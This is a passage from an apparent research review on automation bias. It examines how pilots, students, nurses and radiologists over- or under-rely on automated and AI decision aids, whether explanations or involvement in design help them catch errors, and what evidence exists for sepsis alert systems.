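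Of the 100 events in the flights, the aid failed to announce six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave wrong directions on six other events. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these six directions, although the correct information was on the screen. One student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

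Yet these students underrated the aid, and would have scored as sceptics on a trust questionnaire. The aid announced 94% of events, but they estimated about 81%. By that estimate, it would miss nearly one event in five, which should have been a strong reason to keep watching the instruments.

The students may have looked away from the instruments because waiting for an announcement took less effort. They do not seem to have put that effort into other tasks, because they followed the target no better than the others and found the experiment just as hard. This is automation bias in the strict sense, which can occur even when people do not overestimate the aid. Involvement that only made their opinion of the aid more accurate would therefore not necessarily prevent it.

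The aid still improved overall performance. Students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events on average, compared with about 84 for students without it. On the 88 events where the aid worked properly, the averages were 83 and 72. Whether the overall gain was worthwhile depends on which events the students with the aid missed, since five extra radio reports would not make up for one undetected engine failure.

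### Professional pilots

Pilots also follow wrong automated advice, even though their training might give them discipline that students lack. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, tested pilots in a simulator where an automated checklist wrongly advised shutting down an engine that was not on fire. Jovchevski and colleagues report that 75% of pilots with the automated checklist shut down the engine, compared with 25% of those with a traditional one, despite cockpit indicators that contradicted the advice.

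The study compared two checklists, so it provides little evidence about whether long use of either one made pilots more compliant. It does show that knowing how to fly is not enough to protect people from bad automated advice. Some pilots also choose the wrong engine with no automation to mislead them, as 25% did here.

*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reports a later simulator study of pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the traditional dials. Trying to make some pilots more accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other information. The second finding is only a correlation, and conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more.

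In the same study, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones, according to Jovchevski and colleagues. The complacency loop is one possible explanation, because the experienced pilots had spent more years with automation that rarely failed. But researchers cannot assign years of experience at random. Pilots with long careers are also older, may have trained on different aircraft, and may have more fixed routines for scanning their instruments.

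The pattern does not hold everywhere. Jovchevski and colleagues contrast it with a 2023 mammogram study by Dratsch and others, in which wrong AI suggestions made radiologists at all experience levels less accurate, but less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow them. Earlier reviews summarised by Romeo and Conti also suggest that experience may reduce overreliance without eliminating it.

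Part of the disagreement probably arises because "experience" can mean experience of the job or experience of the aid. Experience of the job helps a person recognise wrong advice. A senior radiologist, for example, knows more about what tumours look like, regardless of what the software shows. Experience of a reliable aid gives a person fewer reasons to check its advice. Airline pilots gain both kinds together, so researchers cannot tell from flying hours which one affected the result. Nurses who help design a sepsis model mainly gain experience of the aid, because they already know the job.

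In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found complacency in experts as well as novices. They reported that simple practice does not overcome it, and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Practice with an aid that works feeds complacency. Practice with an aid that fails has different effects, and some of the best evidence about them comes from Manzey's own laboratory in Berlin.

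### Training that includes the aid's failures

The Berlin experiments use a simulated spacecraft life-support system that keeps cabin oxygen, pressure and temperature within safe limits. When a valve blocks or a sensor breaks, an aid raises the alarm, names the fault and recommends a repair. Operators can check its diagnosis by clicking to see tank levels, flow rates and graphs. The task is therefore much closer to hospital work than watching four gauges is, and researchers can record exactly what operators look at before they accept the advice.

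Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 engineering students and later excluded one who had not followed instructions. The students first learned to find faults by hand. The researchers then warned them that the diagnostic aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During training, the aid worked perfectly for half the students. For the other half, it missed two of the ten faults, and the researchers made sure they knew.

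In the 100-minute test, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard a warning, 80% failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses. That is a big effect for two failures in an hour of training, though each percentage is based on only about a dozen people. The students with experience had also checked the system more often while the aid was silent, at 19 clicks a minute compared with 14.

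The advantage of failure training did not last beyond the aid's first failure. When the aid missed the thirteenth fault, 22% of the students without the training overlooked it, against 18% of those with it. Students without the training had apparently learned as much from one real failure as the others had from the training. A first failure is harmless in a simulation, but in an aircraft or a hospital it may kill someone.

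Experiencing misses did not help the students catch a wrong diagnosis. On the fourteenth fault, the aid named the wrong cause, and 74% of the students ordered the repair it recommended, with almost the same proportion in both groups. Those who caught the error had checked 89% of the relevant readings on the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who did not.

An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper found the reverse. As Bahner and colleagues describe it, students who had received wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely when the aid gave no alarm. People seem to treat the alarm and the diagnosis as separate functions, and a failure in one does not make them suspicious of the other.

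This is a limited form of the benefit that the calibration view predicts. The students became more careful about the function that had failed, rather than simply losing faith in the whole aid, as people tend to after correcting a system's mistakes. But the training must cover every important kind of failure. A design team that reviews a list of sepsis alerts will see many false alarms, but it will see the patients the model missed only if someone searches the records for them. If the Berlin results carry over, such a team would learn to question the model's alerts but would still trust the model when it gives no alert.

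The experiment also separates hearing about failure from experiencing it. Every student knew that the aid was fallible, but the warning did little for most of those who received only the warning. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a case from the 2003 Iraq War in which the US Army's Patriot missile system fired on friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. The operators acted on the system's classification of the targets even though they had noticed that it was unreliable. A nurse who hears in a design meeting that the model "sometimes misses cases" has received the same general kind of warning as the students.

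### How long the lesson lasts

Reichenbach and colleagues tested the loop with 88 engineering students and a newer version of the simulation. Some students received five correct diagnoses before a wrong one at the end of the session, and others received 20. Half of the students in each condition also received a wrong diagnosis at the beginning, which made four groups of 22. The number in each group who followed the final wrong diagnosis is listed below.

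| Correct diagnoses before the final one | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 (27%) | 0 (0%) |
| 20 | 3 (14%) | 2 (9%) |

One early failure reduced the overall error rate from about 20% to about 5%. Trust fell sharply after the failure and recovered slowly while the aid worked correctly, but stayed below that of the group that had seen no failure. The students who had seen a failure also kept checking more of the readings needed to verify each correct diagnosis (97%, compared with 92% for the others), without taking significantly longer to decide.

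The evidence for the other half of the loop was weaker. Students who had seen no failure trusted the aid more as correct diagnoses accumulated, but they did not check it significantly less. They were also no more likely to follow the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after five. If anything, they were less likely to, but there were so few errors that this could easily be chance. Two hours may be too short for complacency to develop in people who know they are in an experiment, and it could still develop over months of night shifts.

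Far fewer people accepted the wrong diagnosis in this experiment than in the 2008 one, even without an earlier failure. One possible reason is that Reichenbach and colleagues admitted only students who had passed a test of diagnosing faults by hand. These students checked nearly all the relevant readings, compared with about 60% in the 2008 experiment. The experiments differed in other ways, so this is only a guess, but being able to diagnose faults unaided may matter more than familiarity with the aid.

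Checking does not always prevent overreliance, either. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading that contradicted it. Four of these five could not properly report the readings afterwards, so they had apparently not taken them in. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish "weak" automation bias, where people do not consult the contrary evidence, from "strong" automation bias, where they know of it and follow the aid anyway. These four students do not fit neatly into either category. A hospital that audited only whether nurses had opened the patient's chart would miss this kind of error.

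These experiments help to explain why seeing errors was less useful to the people in *To Err Is AI!*, who relied on an AI system less after debugging it. When the spacecraft operators doubted a diagnosis, they could check it against readings independent of the aid. People who become suspicious of an aid but cannot check its advice can only accept less of it, whether it is right or wrong. Reichenbach and colleagues did not report how often students rejected correct diagnoses, so it is unclear how much better the students became at telling correct diagnoses from incorrect ones.

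### Drafting the plan and receiving it

Users can also take part in each decision, even if they didn't help design the aid. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, had 30 airline pilots change their route during a flight using different versions of a planning system. One version let pilots sketch their own alternatives and worked out the consequences, while another could also propose a complete route. Pilots who received a poor proposal were more likely to choose that route than pilots who had to work out a route themselves.

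A pilot who sketches a route before seeing the computer's proposal has already thought about the weather and has a route to compare with the proposal. A pilot who starts from the proposal tends to look for reasons to accept or reject it, which takes less thought and covers fewer alternatives. This kind of involvement prepares people to judge a particular piece of advice, whether or not they helped build the aid. However, it takes time on every decision, and saving that time may have been the reason for buying the aid.

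Involving users in design can also lead to an aid that reasons as they do. In *Strategic Conformance* (2016), Westin, Borst and Hilburn discuss their study of how such a match affects air traffic controllers. Controllers first resolved conflicts between aircraft in a simulator. Later they saw advice that supposedly came from a machine but was actually either a replay of their own solution or a colleague's different one. They accepted their own solutions more often, agreed with them more and responded to them faster.

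Controllers had some reason to favor advice that matched their own style. They can judge a familiar kind of solution quickly and may already have a plan for what to do next. The other solutions were also workable, so rejecting them was often a matter of preference. In this setting, matching advice to the user's style corrects some underuse with little loss of safety.

An aid that reproduces its user's judgement cannot help when that judgement is wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a controller and an aid each misjudge 20% of conflicts in a yes/no task. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 4% of cases, and they disagree in 32%, which gives the controller a reason to look again each time. If the aid reproduces the controller's judgement exactly, both are wrong in 20% of cases and they never disagree, so the controller will think the aid is excellent and catch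 none of its errors.

Real aids would fall somewhere between these extremes. The vending-machine algorithm that started from workers' own predictions is a mild example. A measure of reliance based on disagreements between users and the aid would miss the problem, because they don't disagree when they make the same error. Developers could look for it by comparing the aid's errors with its users' unaided errors, both before and after the users give input on the aid.

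### Knowing about AI in general

Some users are already familiar with AI from other systems. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to AI. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little more, and levelled off among those with the most knowledge and experience. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know little about a subject overestimate their knowledge.

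If the curve is right, a short course could increase overreliance. A nurse who had avoided AI might learn just enough in two design workshops to go from mild aversion to deferring too readily. But the curve is based on different people measured at one time, so it doesn't show how anyone changes as they learn. Those with the most background in AI may have been more analytical to begin with. The participants were also members of the public doing an unfamiliar task, with no special knowledge of aircraft to check the advice against.

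The finding also concerns AI as a category, and the Berlin students did not generalise even between two functions of the same aid. So it seems unlikely that years of using chatbots would teach a nurse which patients a sepsis model misses, though general knowledge of AI might still help by making her try to find out.

### Separating familiarity from involvement

None of these experiments compared people who had helped design automation with people who had not. Their results support conflicting predictions about those who helped. People who help develop an aid have usually seen it fail during development, which should make them more careful. But they have also used it for longer, and if it improved before release, most of their recent experience is of an aid that works, which could make them complacent.

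Airlines could test this fairly easily, because their pilots return to simulators for regular training. An airline introducing a new aid for choosing an alternate airport could randomly assign pilots to three groups. The first would help design the aid, the second would spend the same number of hours using successive versions without any say in the design, and the third would receive only the finished aid. Half of each group would also go through a session of staged failures. If the first two groups later did equally well, familiarity would explain any advantage they had over the third.

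The staged failures should include both cases where the aid gives no alert when it should and cases where it gives confident but wrong advice, since learning about one kind does not seem to help with the other. The simulator should record which instruments pilots consulted, and an interviewer should ask them immediately afterwards what they saw. Otherwise the airline could not distinguish pilots who didn't look from those who looked but followed the aid anyway, and the two groups need different training. The test should also include correct advice that resembles the staged errors.

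Timing the test would be the hardest part. The loop predicts that all the groups will check less after months of trouble-free use, so the airline should run the test soon after the launch and again perhaps a year later. The two tests need different pilots, because experiencing one failure changes how people behave at the next, as it did in Berlin. To detect a fall in errors from 20% to 5%, roughly the effect Reichenbach and colleagues found, the airline would need about 75 pilots in each group for each test.

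## Whether explanations help users catch errors

The spacecraft operators in Berlin could check a diagnosis against tank levels and flow rates, but a nurse has no similarly quick way to check a sepsis score. Nurses on a design team may well ask for an explanation with each alert for this reason. The explanation they get is usually a short list of reasons, such as a fast pulse, a low temperature and the patient's age.

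The list might help the nurse catch an error. If it includes a temperature of 34°C and the patient feels warm, she can see within seconds that the reading is probably wrong and the alert may be false. But she may also glance at the list, find the reasons sensible and conclude that the model is reliable, which makes her less likely to open the patient's chart. One explanation can have both effects, so researchers have to measure which is larger.

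### Explanations that make checking cheap

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023, first posted in 2022) argue that people choose, not always consciously, between relying on an aid and engaging with the task, depending on how much effort each takes and how much a right answer is worth to them. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier. The explanations in some earlier experiments didn't do this. For example, an AI that estimated the calories in a photographed meal explained its estimate by listing the ingredients, but guessing the calories in each ingredient is about as hard as guessing the total.

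In the earlier example, a one-minute check saved time only if more than one piece of advice in 60 was wrong. An explanation that cut the check to ten seconds would lower that threshold to one in 360.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five experiments with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. The mazes measured 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, some also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, and others got the path as a written list of moves ("left, up, right"). When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who traced the path could find the mistake.

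Highlighted paths reduced overreliance in the hard mazes but made no detectable difference in the easy and medium ones. The paper's estimates appear to be in log-odds. If so, the odds of accepting a wrong exit in a hard maze were nearly six times as high without the highlighted path, with a plausible range of about 2.4 to 16. Written paths contained the same moves but did not reduce overreliance at any level of difficulty. Participants had to trace the written moves through the maze themselves, which was apparently too much work.

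In a smaller test, the highlighting changed colour where the path crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong exit. They saw only about 45 wrong suggestions between them, so the true rate could be as high as about 6%. Among 114 people working on hard mazes, overreliance was also lower when each correct answer earned 50 cents rather than one cent.

These results show that explanations can help people catch errors, but a maze is an unusually favourable case because everything needed to check the path is on the screen, and a wrong path always crosses a wall. A sepsis model's list of reasons doesn't allow the same check. Even if the patient's pulse is fast and did raise the score, the alert can still be false. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that they used perfect explanations and that the highlights in many real applications give only incomplete information about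 how a model works.

### Explanations as a sign of competence

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, tested for the harmful effect. Their 200 online participants judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000, and could change their answer after seeing an AI's judgement. About half also saw how much each feature of the car raised or lowered the AI's estimate. The AI misjudged half the cars because the researchers had tampered with its inputs.

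The researchers asked participants to rate how transparent and competent the AI was and how responsible it was for the outcome, then related these ratings to how many times each person gave up a right answer for wrong advice. Among people with similar views of the AI's competence and responsibility, those who found it more transparent made fewer of these harmful switches (an effect of −0.255 in the statistical model). But people who found it more transparent also tended to think it more competent and more responsible, and both beliefs were associated with more harmful switches (+0.211 and +0.217). The three effects add up to +0.173, so perceived transparency was associated with slightly more overreliance overall.

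Perceived transparency had almost the same overall association with helpful switches, from a wrong answer to right advice (+0.174), as with harmful ones. People who found the AI transparent followed it more whether it was right or wrong, much like the people who described birds to an AI before it identified them.

The study is weaker evidence about explanations themselves. Seeing them raised perceived transparency only modestly (0.192). Multiplying this by the link between perceived transparency and harmful switches (0.173) gives an effect of only about 0.03. The simple correlation between seeing explanations and making harmful switches was 0.105, which could easily be chance in a sample of 200. Participants also rated the AI after the task, so some may have called it competent to justify having followed it.

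The finding about responsibility is still relevant to user involvement. A nurse who helped choose a model's explanations may feel more responsible for what happens after an alert and so check more, or she may feel that the design team has already done the checking. Matschak and colleagues' participants had no part in the design, so their results cannot show which is more likely.

Other experiments also give little reason to think that explanations help people tell when an AI is right or wrong. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan and Marusich (2020) found that people could to some extent tell when an AI was right, but that adding an explanation made no significant difference to this ability. Srinivasan and Thomason cite earlier work in which people tended to believe long written explanations that seemed plausible, without examining their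 accuracy or logic.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised the odds of a correct final decision by about 16%. This gain may not have come from catching more errors, because the explanations' effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. The aid was right 75% of the time, so people could have improved their results just by following it a little more often.

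### Asking users to answer first

If explanations persuade people too easily, designers could make users commit to an answer before they see any advice. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested this and two other "cognitive forcing" designs, one that delayed the advice and one that showed it only on request. Among 199 participants, the forcing designs led to less overreliance than simple explanations. But according to Vasconcelos and colleagues' summary, participants also accepted correct advice less often, and they performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

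Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, found the opposite effect on overreliance. Their 298 participants imagined working in a university support office and judged whether 15 students would graduate or drop out. An AI predicted each student's outcome and was wrong about four. Roughly half the participants answered before seeing the prediction, and the others did not. About half of each group saw an explanation listing the three facts about the student that best supported the prediction.

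Answering before seeing the prediction increased overreliance, multiplying the odds of accepting a wrong prediction by about 1.6. Explanations had no significant effect on overreliance. This is not very surprising, since the software chose facts that agreed with the prediction, so even a wrong prediction came with three supporting facts. The effect of explanations on trust depended on whether people answered first. Among those who did, average trust on a five-point scale was higher with explanations than without them (3.34 versus 3.20), but among those who saw the prediction immediately, it was lower (3.09 versus 3.25).

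Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already thought about a student were more open to the AI's view afterwards. Alternatively, some participants may have first made the same mistake as the AI and then taken its agreement as confirmation. The result is based on only four wrong predictions and might have been different with other cases. Still, it casts doubt on the assumption that two-step experiments make people look more independent than they would be at work.

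An explanation can also weaken the benefit of answering first. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), some participants answered first and then read why the AI's choice was better than theirs. They overrelied on the AI about as much as people who got an ordinary explanation without answering first. The paper suggests that an explanation aimed at a person's own answer may be more persuasive, even when that answer is right.

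In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (*Cognitive Research*, 2026), Kokje, Lermer and colleagues studied the timing of advice in three experiments. In the third, 86 people decided whether pairs of photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. Participants saw the AI's answer together with the faces for some pairs, while for others they answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. The paper gives each kind of error as a share of all decisions, and the table converts these into shares of the AI's right or wrong answers.

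| | Advice shown with the faces | Advice shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Right AI answers that participants rejected | 6% | 4% |
| Wrong AI answers that participants saw and accepted | 28% | 12% |
| Wrong AI answers that matched the participant's first answer | does not apply | 26% |
| Wrong final decisions when the AI was wrong | 28% | 38% |

Participants made more wrong decisions on pairs the AI got wrong when they answered first, because they often made the same mistake as the AI and then received no warning. Counting only the wrong advice that people saw and accepted would miss these errors and suggest that answering first had more than halved overreliance. In a yes/no task, anyone who disagrees with a wrong AI is right, so advice that appears only after a disagreement may mislead them and can never correct them. If the AI is right, such advice can only help. The design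 therefore suits an accurate aid whose users need correcting, but it doesn't help them correct the aid. Overall accuracy was 93.2% with this design and 92.3% when advice appeared immediately, a difference that was not significant.

In another of their experiments, with 77 people, the AI's answer came with a similarity score, either automatically or on request. When the score was optional, people asked for it in 12.6% of cases and then followed the AI less, apparently because they already doubted it. Overall, the scores were no more helpful than the plain answer, and a score such as 58% does not identify anything in the two faces that a person could check.

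### Questions instead of reasons

An aid can also ask users questions about its advice. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) had 108 people answer 20 questions about meals for managing diabetes, first alone, then with an AI's suggestion, and then with one of six kinds of additional support. Before the additional support appeared, participants who had first been right switched to a wrong answer 46% of the time when the AI was wrong, and those who had first been wrong switched to the right answer 42% of the time when it was right. They therefore showed almost no sign of telling good advice from bad at that stage.

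Reliance improved significantly among people who got questions from the AI, meaning that they were more likely to follow right suggestions and less likely to follow wrong ones. It also improved among people who saw figures for the AI's confidence and their own, but it did not improve significantly with written or visual explanations. One participant who got questions noticed that the AI kept mentioning pizza when there was none on the plate, which was an easy mistake to see.

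The study does not establish that questions work better than explanations. Each group had only 18 people, and a significant improvement in one group but not in another does not show that the groups differed. The questions did not significantly improve decision accuracy (p = 0.302), and the paper later contradicts itself by describing them as reducing the quality of reliance while improving accuracy.

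*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which presenting an assessment as a question improved people's discernment more than giving a causal explanation did. It also cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs, meant to make people think harder, did not reduce bias from an AI's recommendations. Making people think harder probably helps little unless they have something to check the advice against.

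### Explanations that users choose or shape

*Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) came closest to testing whether users can design a better explanation. Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative with help from an AI that highlighted the words behind its prediction. The researchers first asked people which words mattered in a small set of reviews. A separate model then used their answers to predict which words people would find relevant in new reviews, and the display prioritized those words.

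In one experiment, 118 participants worked with either ordinary explanations or explanations based on their own input, which they gave by choosing relevant words or criticising the AI's choices. In the other, 161 participants worked with explanations based on input from a panel of similar people. Overreliance fell with the panel's input. People who gave their own input found the AI more useful, but they had more work to do and did not show the same fall, although Lai and colleagues advise caution about that sample. If this difference is real, a hospital could get better explanations by consulting a few nurses, but taking part would give those nurses no special protection against overreliance.

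Choosing reasons that users find relevant can also hide faulty ones. Suppose a sepsis model has learned to rely on the time of day because night staff record readings differently. Nurses would probably call the time irrelevant, and an explanation built around their preferences might leave it out. They would then see only sensible reasons for the score, even though it partly depended on the time of day.

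Users can also prefer explanations that are less helpful for catching errors. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked people whether the fat content of pictured meals exceeded a given percentage. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time explained its answers either by showing four meals it classed as similar or by listing the ingredients it had recognised. People were better at noticing its errors when they saw the similar meals, but they preferred and trusted the ingredient lists more.

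The preference reversed in a second experiment, in which 183 people only had to predict what the AI would decide. They preferred and trusted the explanations that showed similar meals. This is a problem for co-design, because a workshop is more like the prediction task than a shift on a ward. Workshop participants study an explanation because they are asked to, while a nurse with six patients can ignore it. A nurse's preferences in the workshop may not even predict her preferences at work, let alone whether she will catch errors.

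*Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) reports a similar mismatch between preference and performance among 30 people. They ranked decision trees, which show a choice as a branching diagram, below explanations in words and maps of important features. Yet they made fewer mistakes in a row with the trees, which also took longer to use. People did not do best with the kind of explanation they preferred.

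A likely reason is that people judge an explanation by how easily they can read it, while catching an error depends on how easily they can check it. Ease of reading and ease of checking went together in the maze experiments, where participants gave up more pay for highlighted paths than for written ones, and the highlighted paths also led to less overreliance. But an explanation can also read smoothly and contain nothing to check, as can happen with a well-written paragraph from a language model.

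### The test for a safeguard

A hospital could start with an inexpensive test that gives experienced nurses a set of past alerts, some of them false, along with the model's actual explanations and the patients' charts. The nurses would identify the false alerts with no time limit. If they did no better than colleagues who had only the charts, the explanations would contain nothing useful for catching errors and would be unlikely to help a busy nurse.

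Explanations that passed would need a second test under a normal workload. The hospital would randomly assign nurses to see the same advice with or without an explanation, then count how much right and wrong advice each group accepted. The wrong advice should include cases that nurses tend to misjudge in the same way as the model, and the count should include nurses who agreed with the wrong advice from the start. An explanation should count as a safeguard only if it reduces the acceptance rate clearly more for wrong advice than for right advice.

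As with user involvement, a rise in overall accuracy can hide a rise in overreliance. The invented figures below compare two explanations on a yes/no task in which the aid is right 80% of the time.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Discrimination | Accuracy of final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80% | 50% | 30 points | 74% |
| Explanation A | 90% | 60% | 30 points | 80% |
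| Explanation B | 78% | 30% | 48 points | 76% |

Explanation A gives the most accurate decisions, and nurses would probably like it. But with A, nurses let through 120 errors in every 1,000 decisions, compared with 100 without any explanation and 60 with explanation B. The hospital might reasonably choose A to improve its average results, but only B would help them catch more of the model's mistakes.

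## Whether clinicians who help build an aid use it better

Clinicians who help to build a decision aid often go on to use it, and they know enough about patients to catch at least some of its errors. Hospitals are therefore a better setting for testing the three views than an experiment with strangers and uncommon birds. But hospitals mostly judge an aid by whether staff use it and whether patients do better, and neither measure shows whether the staff who helped to build it catch more of its errors.

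### How clinicians take part

Clinicians often begin by defining what the aid should detect. At Duke, a team of clinicians chose the thresholds and time windows that would define sepsis. A computer could then apply the definition to past patients, which spared the clinicians much of the work of labelling the training data. In projects that use scans, clinicians may have to label the images one at a time.

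Clinicians who help build an aid also help decide which errors matter most. According to *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, Duke's clinical leaders prioritized positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are right, and would accept a less interpretable model if it performed better. The team also agreed that one nurse could handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour. A higher alert threshold reduces false alarms, but it makes the same model miss more patients.

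Before launch, a hospital may run a silent trial, in which the model runs on live data but no one acts on its alerts. Duke's lasted three months, and clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases about three days after the model flagged them. This form of failure testing covered false alarms but not missed patients. Because clinical leaders did the reviewing, most of the nurses who would later handle the alerts probably learned little from it.

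Nurses had more influence over the display. The first version let users "snooze" a patient, who then disappeared from the screen for 12 hours. After repeated meetings with nurses, the designers replaced it with a version that kept every patient visible. This may have made it easier to notice a patient who got worse after an initial low score, and it would have helped all nurses, including those who had not attended the meetings.

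### What Duke showed about Sepsis Watch

The evidence on adoption is good. Nurses used Sepsis Watch throughout its six-month pilot, and the first nurses to use it had helped design it. In the four weeks before launch, the physicians and nurses from the design team promoted it to colleagues as a home-grown solution, while the lead statisticians and developers had little contact with front-line staff. However, monitoring Sepsis Watch was an assigned duty, and nurses handed over the tablet at the end of each shift, so their continuous use does not show how many would have chosen to use it.

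The interviews in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* are the closest Duke came to comparing clinicians who had helped develop the system with clinicians who had not. They included eight nurses, three of whom had helped develop it, and seven emergency physicians, one of whom had. The nurses praised its accuracy. The physicians trusted it less and described false alarms and patients it had missed.

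Five of the eight nurses had taken no part in developing the system, so the nurses' greater involvement as a group does not readily explain their trust. Nurses also watched patients remotely and received figures on the programme's success, while physicians examined patients in person and had to take calls that interrupted their work. The physicians may simply have known more about the errors. The researchers warn that including interviewees who had helped develop the system could have made the findings more favourable.

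One physician had noticed that ordering blood cultures seemed to prompt a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. The model does use clinicians' actions as inputs, because they improve its predictions. A physician who knows this can give the call less weight, rather than taking it as independent support for a suspicion that helped to trigger it. On the calibration view, involvement should give clinicians this kind of specific knowledge, but this physician may well have picked it up from daily use.

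There is less evidence on outcomes. A registry entry reproduced in BiotechHunter's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch* lists 32,003 participants and a completion date of July 2019, but the results for patients do not seem to have appeared in a journal. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *2018 Impact Report* states that Duke doubled its compliance with a three-hour sepsis treatment package after the launch. Before the launch, 51% of patients who developed sepsis in the emergency department received an antibiotic, a lactate test and a blood culture within three hours. Double that rate would exceed 100%, so the institute must have used a different measure or group of patients.

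Better compliance with the official US treatment package for sepsis may not save lives either. CIDRAP's *Study finds no link between CMS sepsis bundle, fewer deaths* describes a review that found no evidence of lower mortality among patients whose care complied with it.

Duke published no figures on the acceptance of wrong alerts. Its weekly reports tracked how many patients appeared on the screen, how long they waited there, how many went on to treatment and how promptly those patients received each part of it. A nurse could have passed every false alarm to a physician without scoring badly on any of these measures. Duke also planned to monitor overtreatment, which could reveal some of the harm from false alarms, but not which group, the nurses or the physicians, had failed to stop them.

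Other sepsis systems have better evidence on deaths. Scientific American's *Algorithm That Detects Sepsis Cut Deaths by Nearly 20 Percent* describes a Johns Hopkins University system that about 2,000 clinicians used at five sites. Hospital deaths from sepsis were 18% lower, and clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts. UC San Diego Health (2024) reported that mortality fell 17% with its own model. That figure comes from the before-and-after comparison of 6,217 patients in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, so other changes in care could explain part of the drop.

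Even if the models caused these improvements, clinicians' help in building them may have contributed little. Kim, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, combined 22 studies and found that sepsis alerts in general were associated with lower mortality. In addition, the teams that reported the Johns Hopkins and San Diego results had developed the systems.

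### Trials run by a system's own developers

Developers who evaluate their own systems tend to report better results. *Effects of Computerized Clinical Decision Support Systems on Practitioner Performance and Patient Outcomes* (Garg and colleagues, 2005) reviewed 100 trials. Clinicians' performance improved in 74% of the trials whose authors had developed the system, compared with 28% of the others. *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems* (Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues, 2013) covered 162 randomised trials and found that the odds of success were about four times as high when the developers had evaluated the system, with a plausible range of 1.7 to 11.4.

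Some of this difference may be real. Developers know how to install their system, can fix a fault quickly during the trial, and often test it in the hospital they built it for. They may also choose outcomes it is likely to do well on, or be slower to publish a failure. The reviews can't show how much each factor contributed.

This pattern is a warning that clinicians who help build an aid may judge it too favourably. The developers in these trials had control groups and peer review. A nurse who helped build a sepsis model judges its alerts alone, often in a few minutes, and may never learn whether she was right. If developers' results are partly too favourable even with these checks, her judgement needs an outside check too. This is only an analogy, since the reviews did not measure how clinicians responded to wrong advice.

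The reviews offer little evidence that local user involvement itself helps. *Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems* (Kawamoto, Houlihan and Balas, 2005) found that decision support improved practice in nearly 70% of 70 studies. It considered whether local users had taken part in development, but this was not among the four features that independently predicted success. Those features concerned how the advice reached clinicians, such as whether it appeared automatically during their normal work.

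In a newer review, *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022) combined 55 studies and found that clinicians used the systems on only 34% of the occasions when they could have. They recorded whether each project had consulted local users, but this was not among the predictors in their final statistical model. Clinicians used systems more when the project had checked the quality and availability of the patient data, or had dealt with other obstacles to the desired change, such as the cost of a drug. Clinicians could help with both, so consulting them may still be useful when it leads to such work.

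Kouri and colleagues could say little about developers' influence on use, because developers helped write 48 of the 55 studies. They also counted how often clinicians used or opened an aid, but not whether clinicians followed its advice or the advice was right.

Low use may help explain why decision support often has modest effects. *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing* cites a 2020 analysis of 122 studies in which decision support raised the share of patients receiving the desired care by only 5.8%. *A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions* (Van de Velde, Heselmans and colleagues, 2018) notes that some trials found large gains and others little or no change. Involving clinicians in development could therefore still do good if it encouraged them to use an effective aid.

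### How often wrong advice misleads clinicians

An aid can badly mislead clinicians who had no part in building it. In Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram study, 27 radiologists received suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten were correct, to build credibility. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right, but 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

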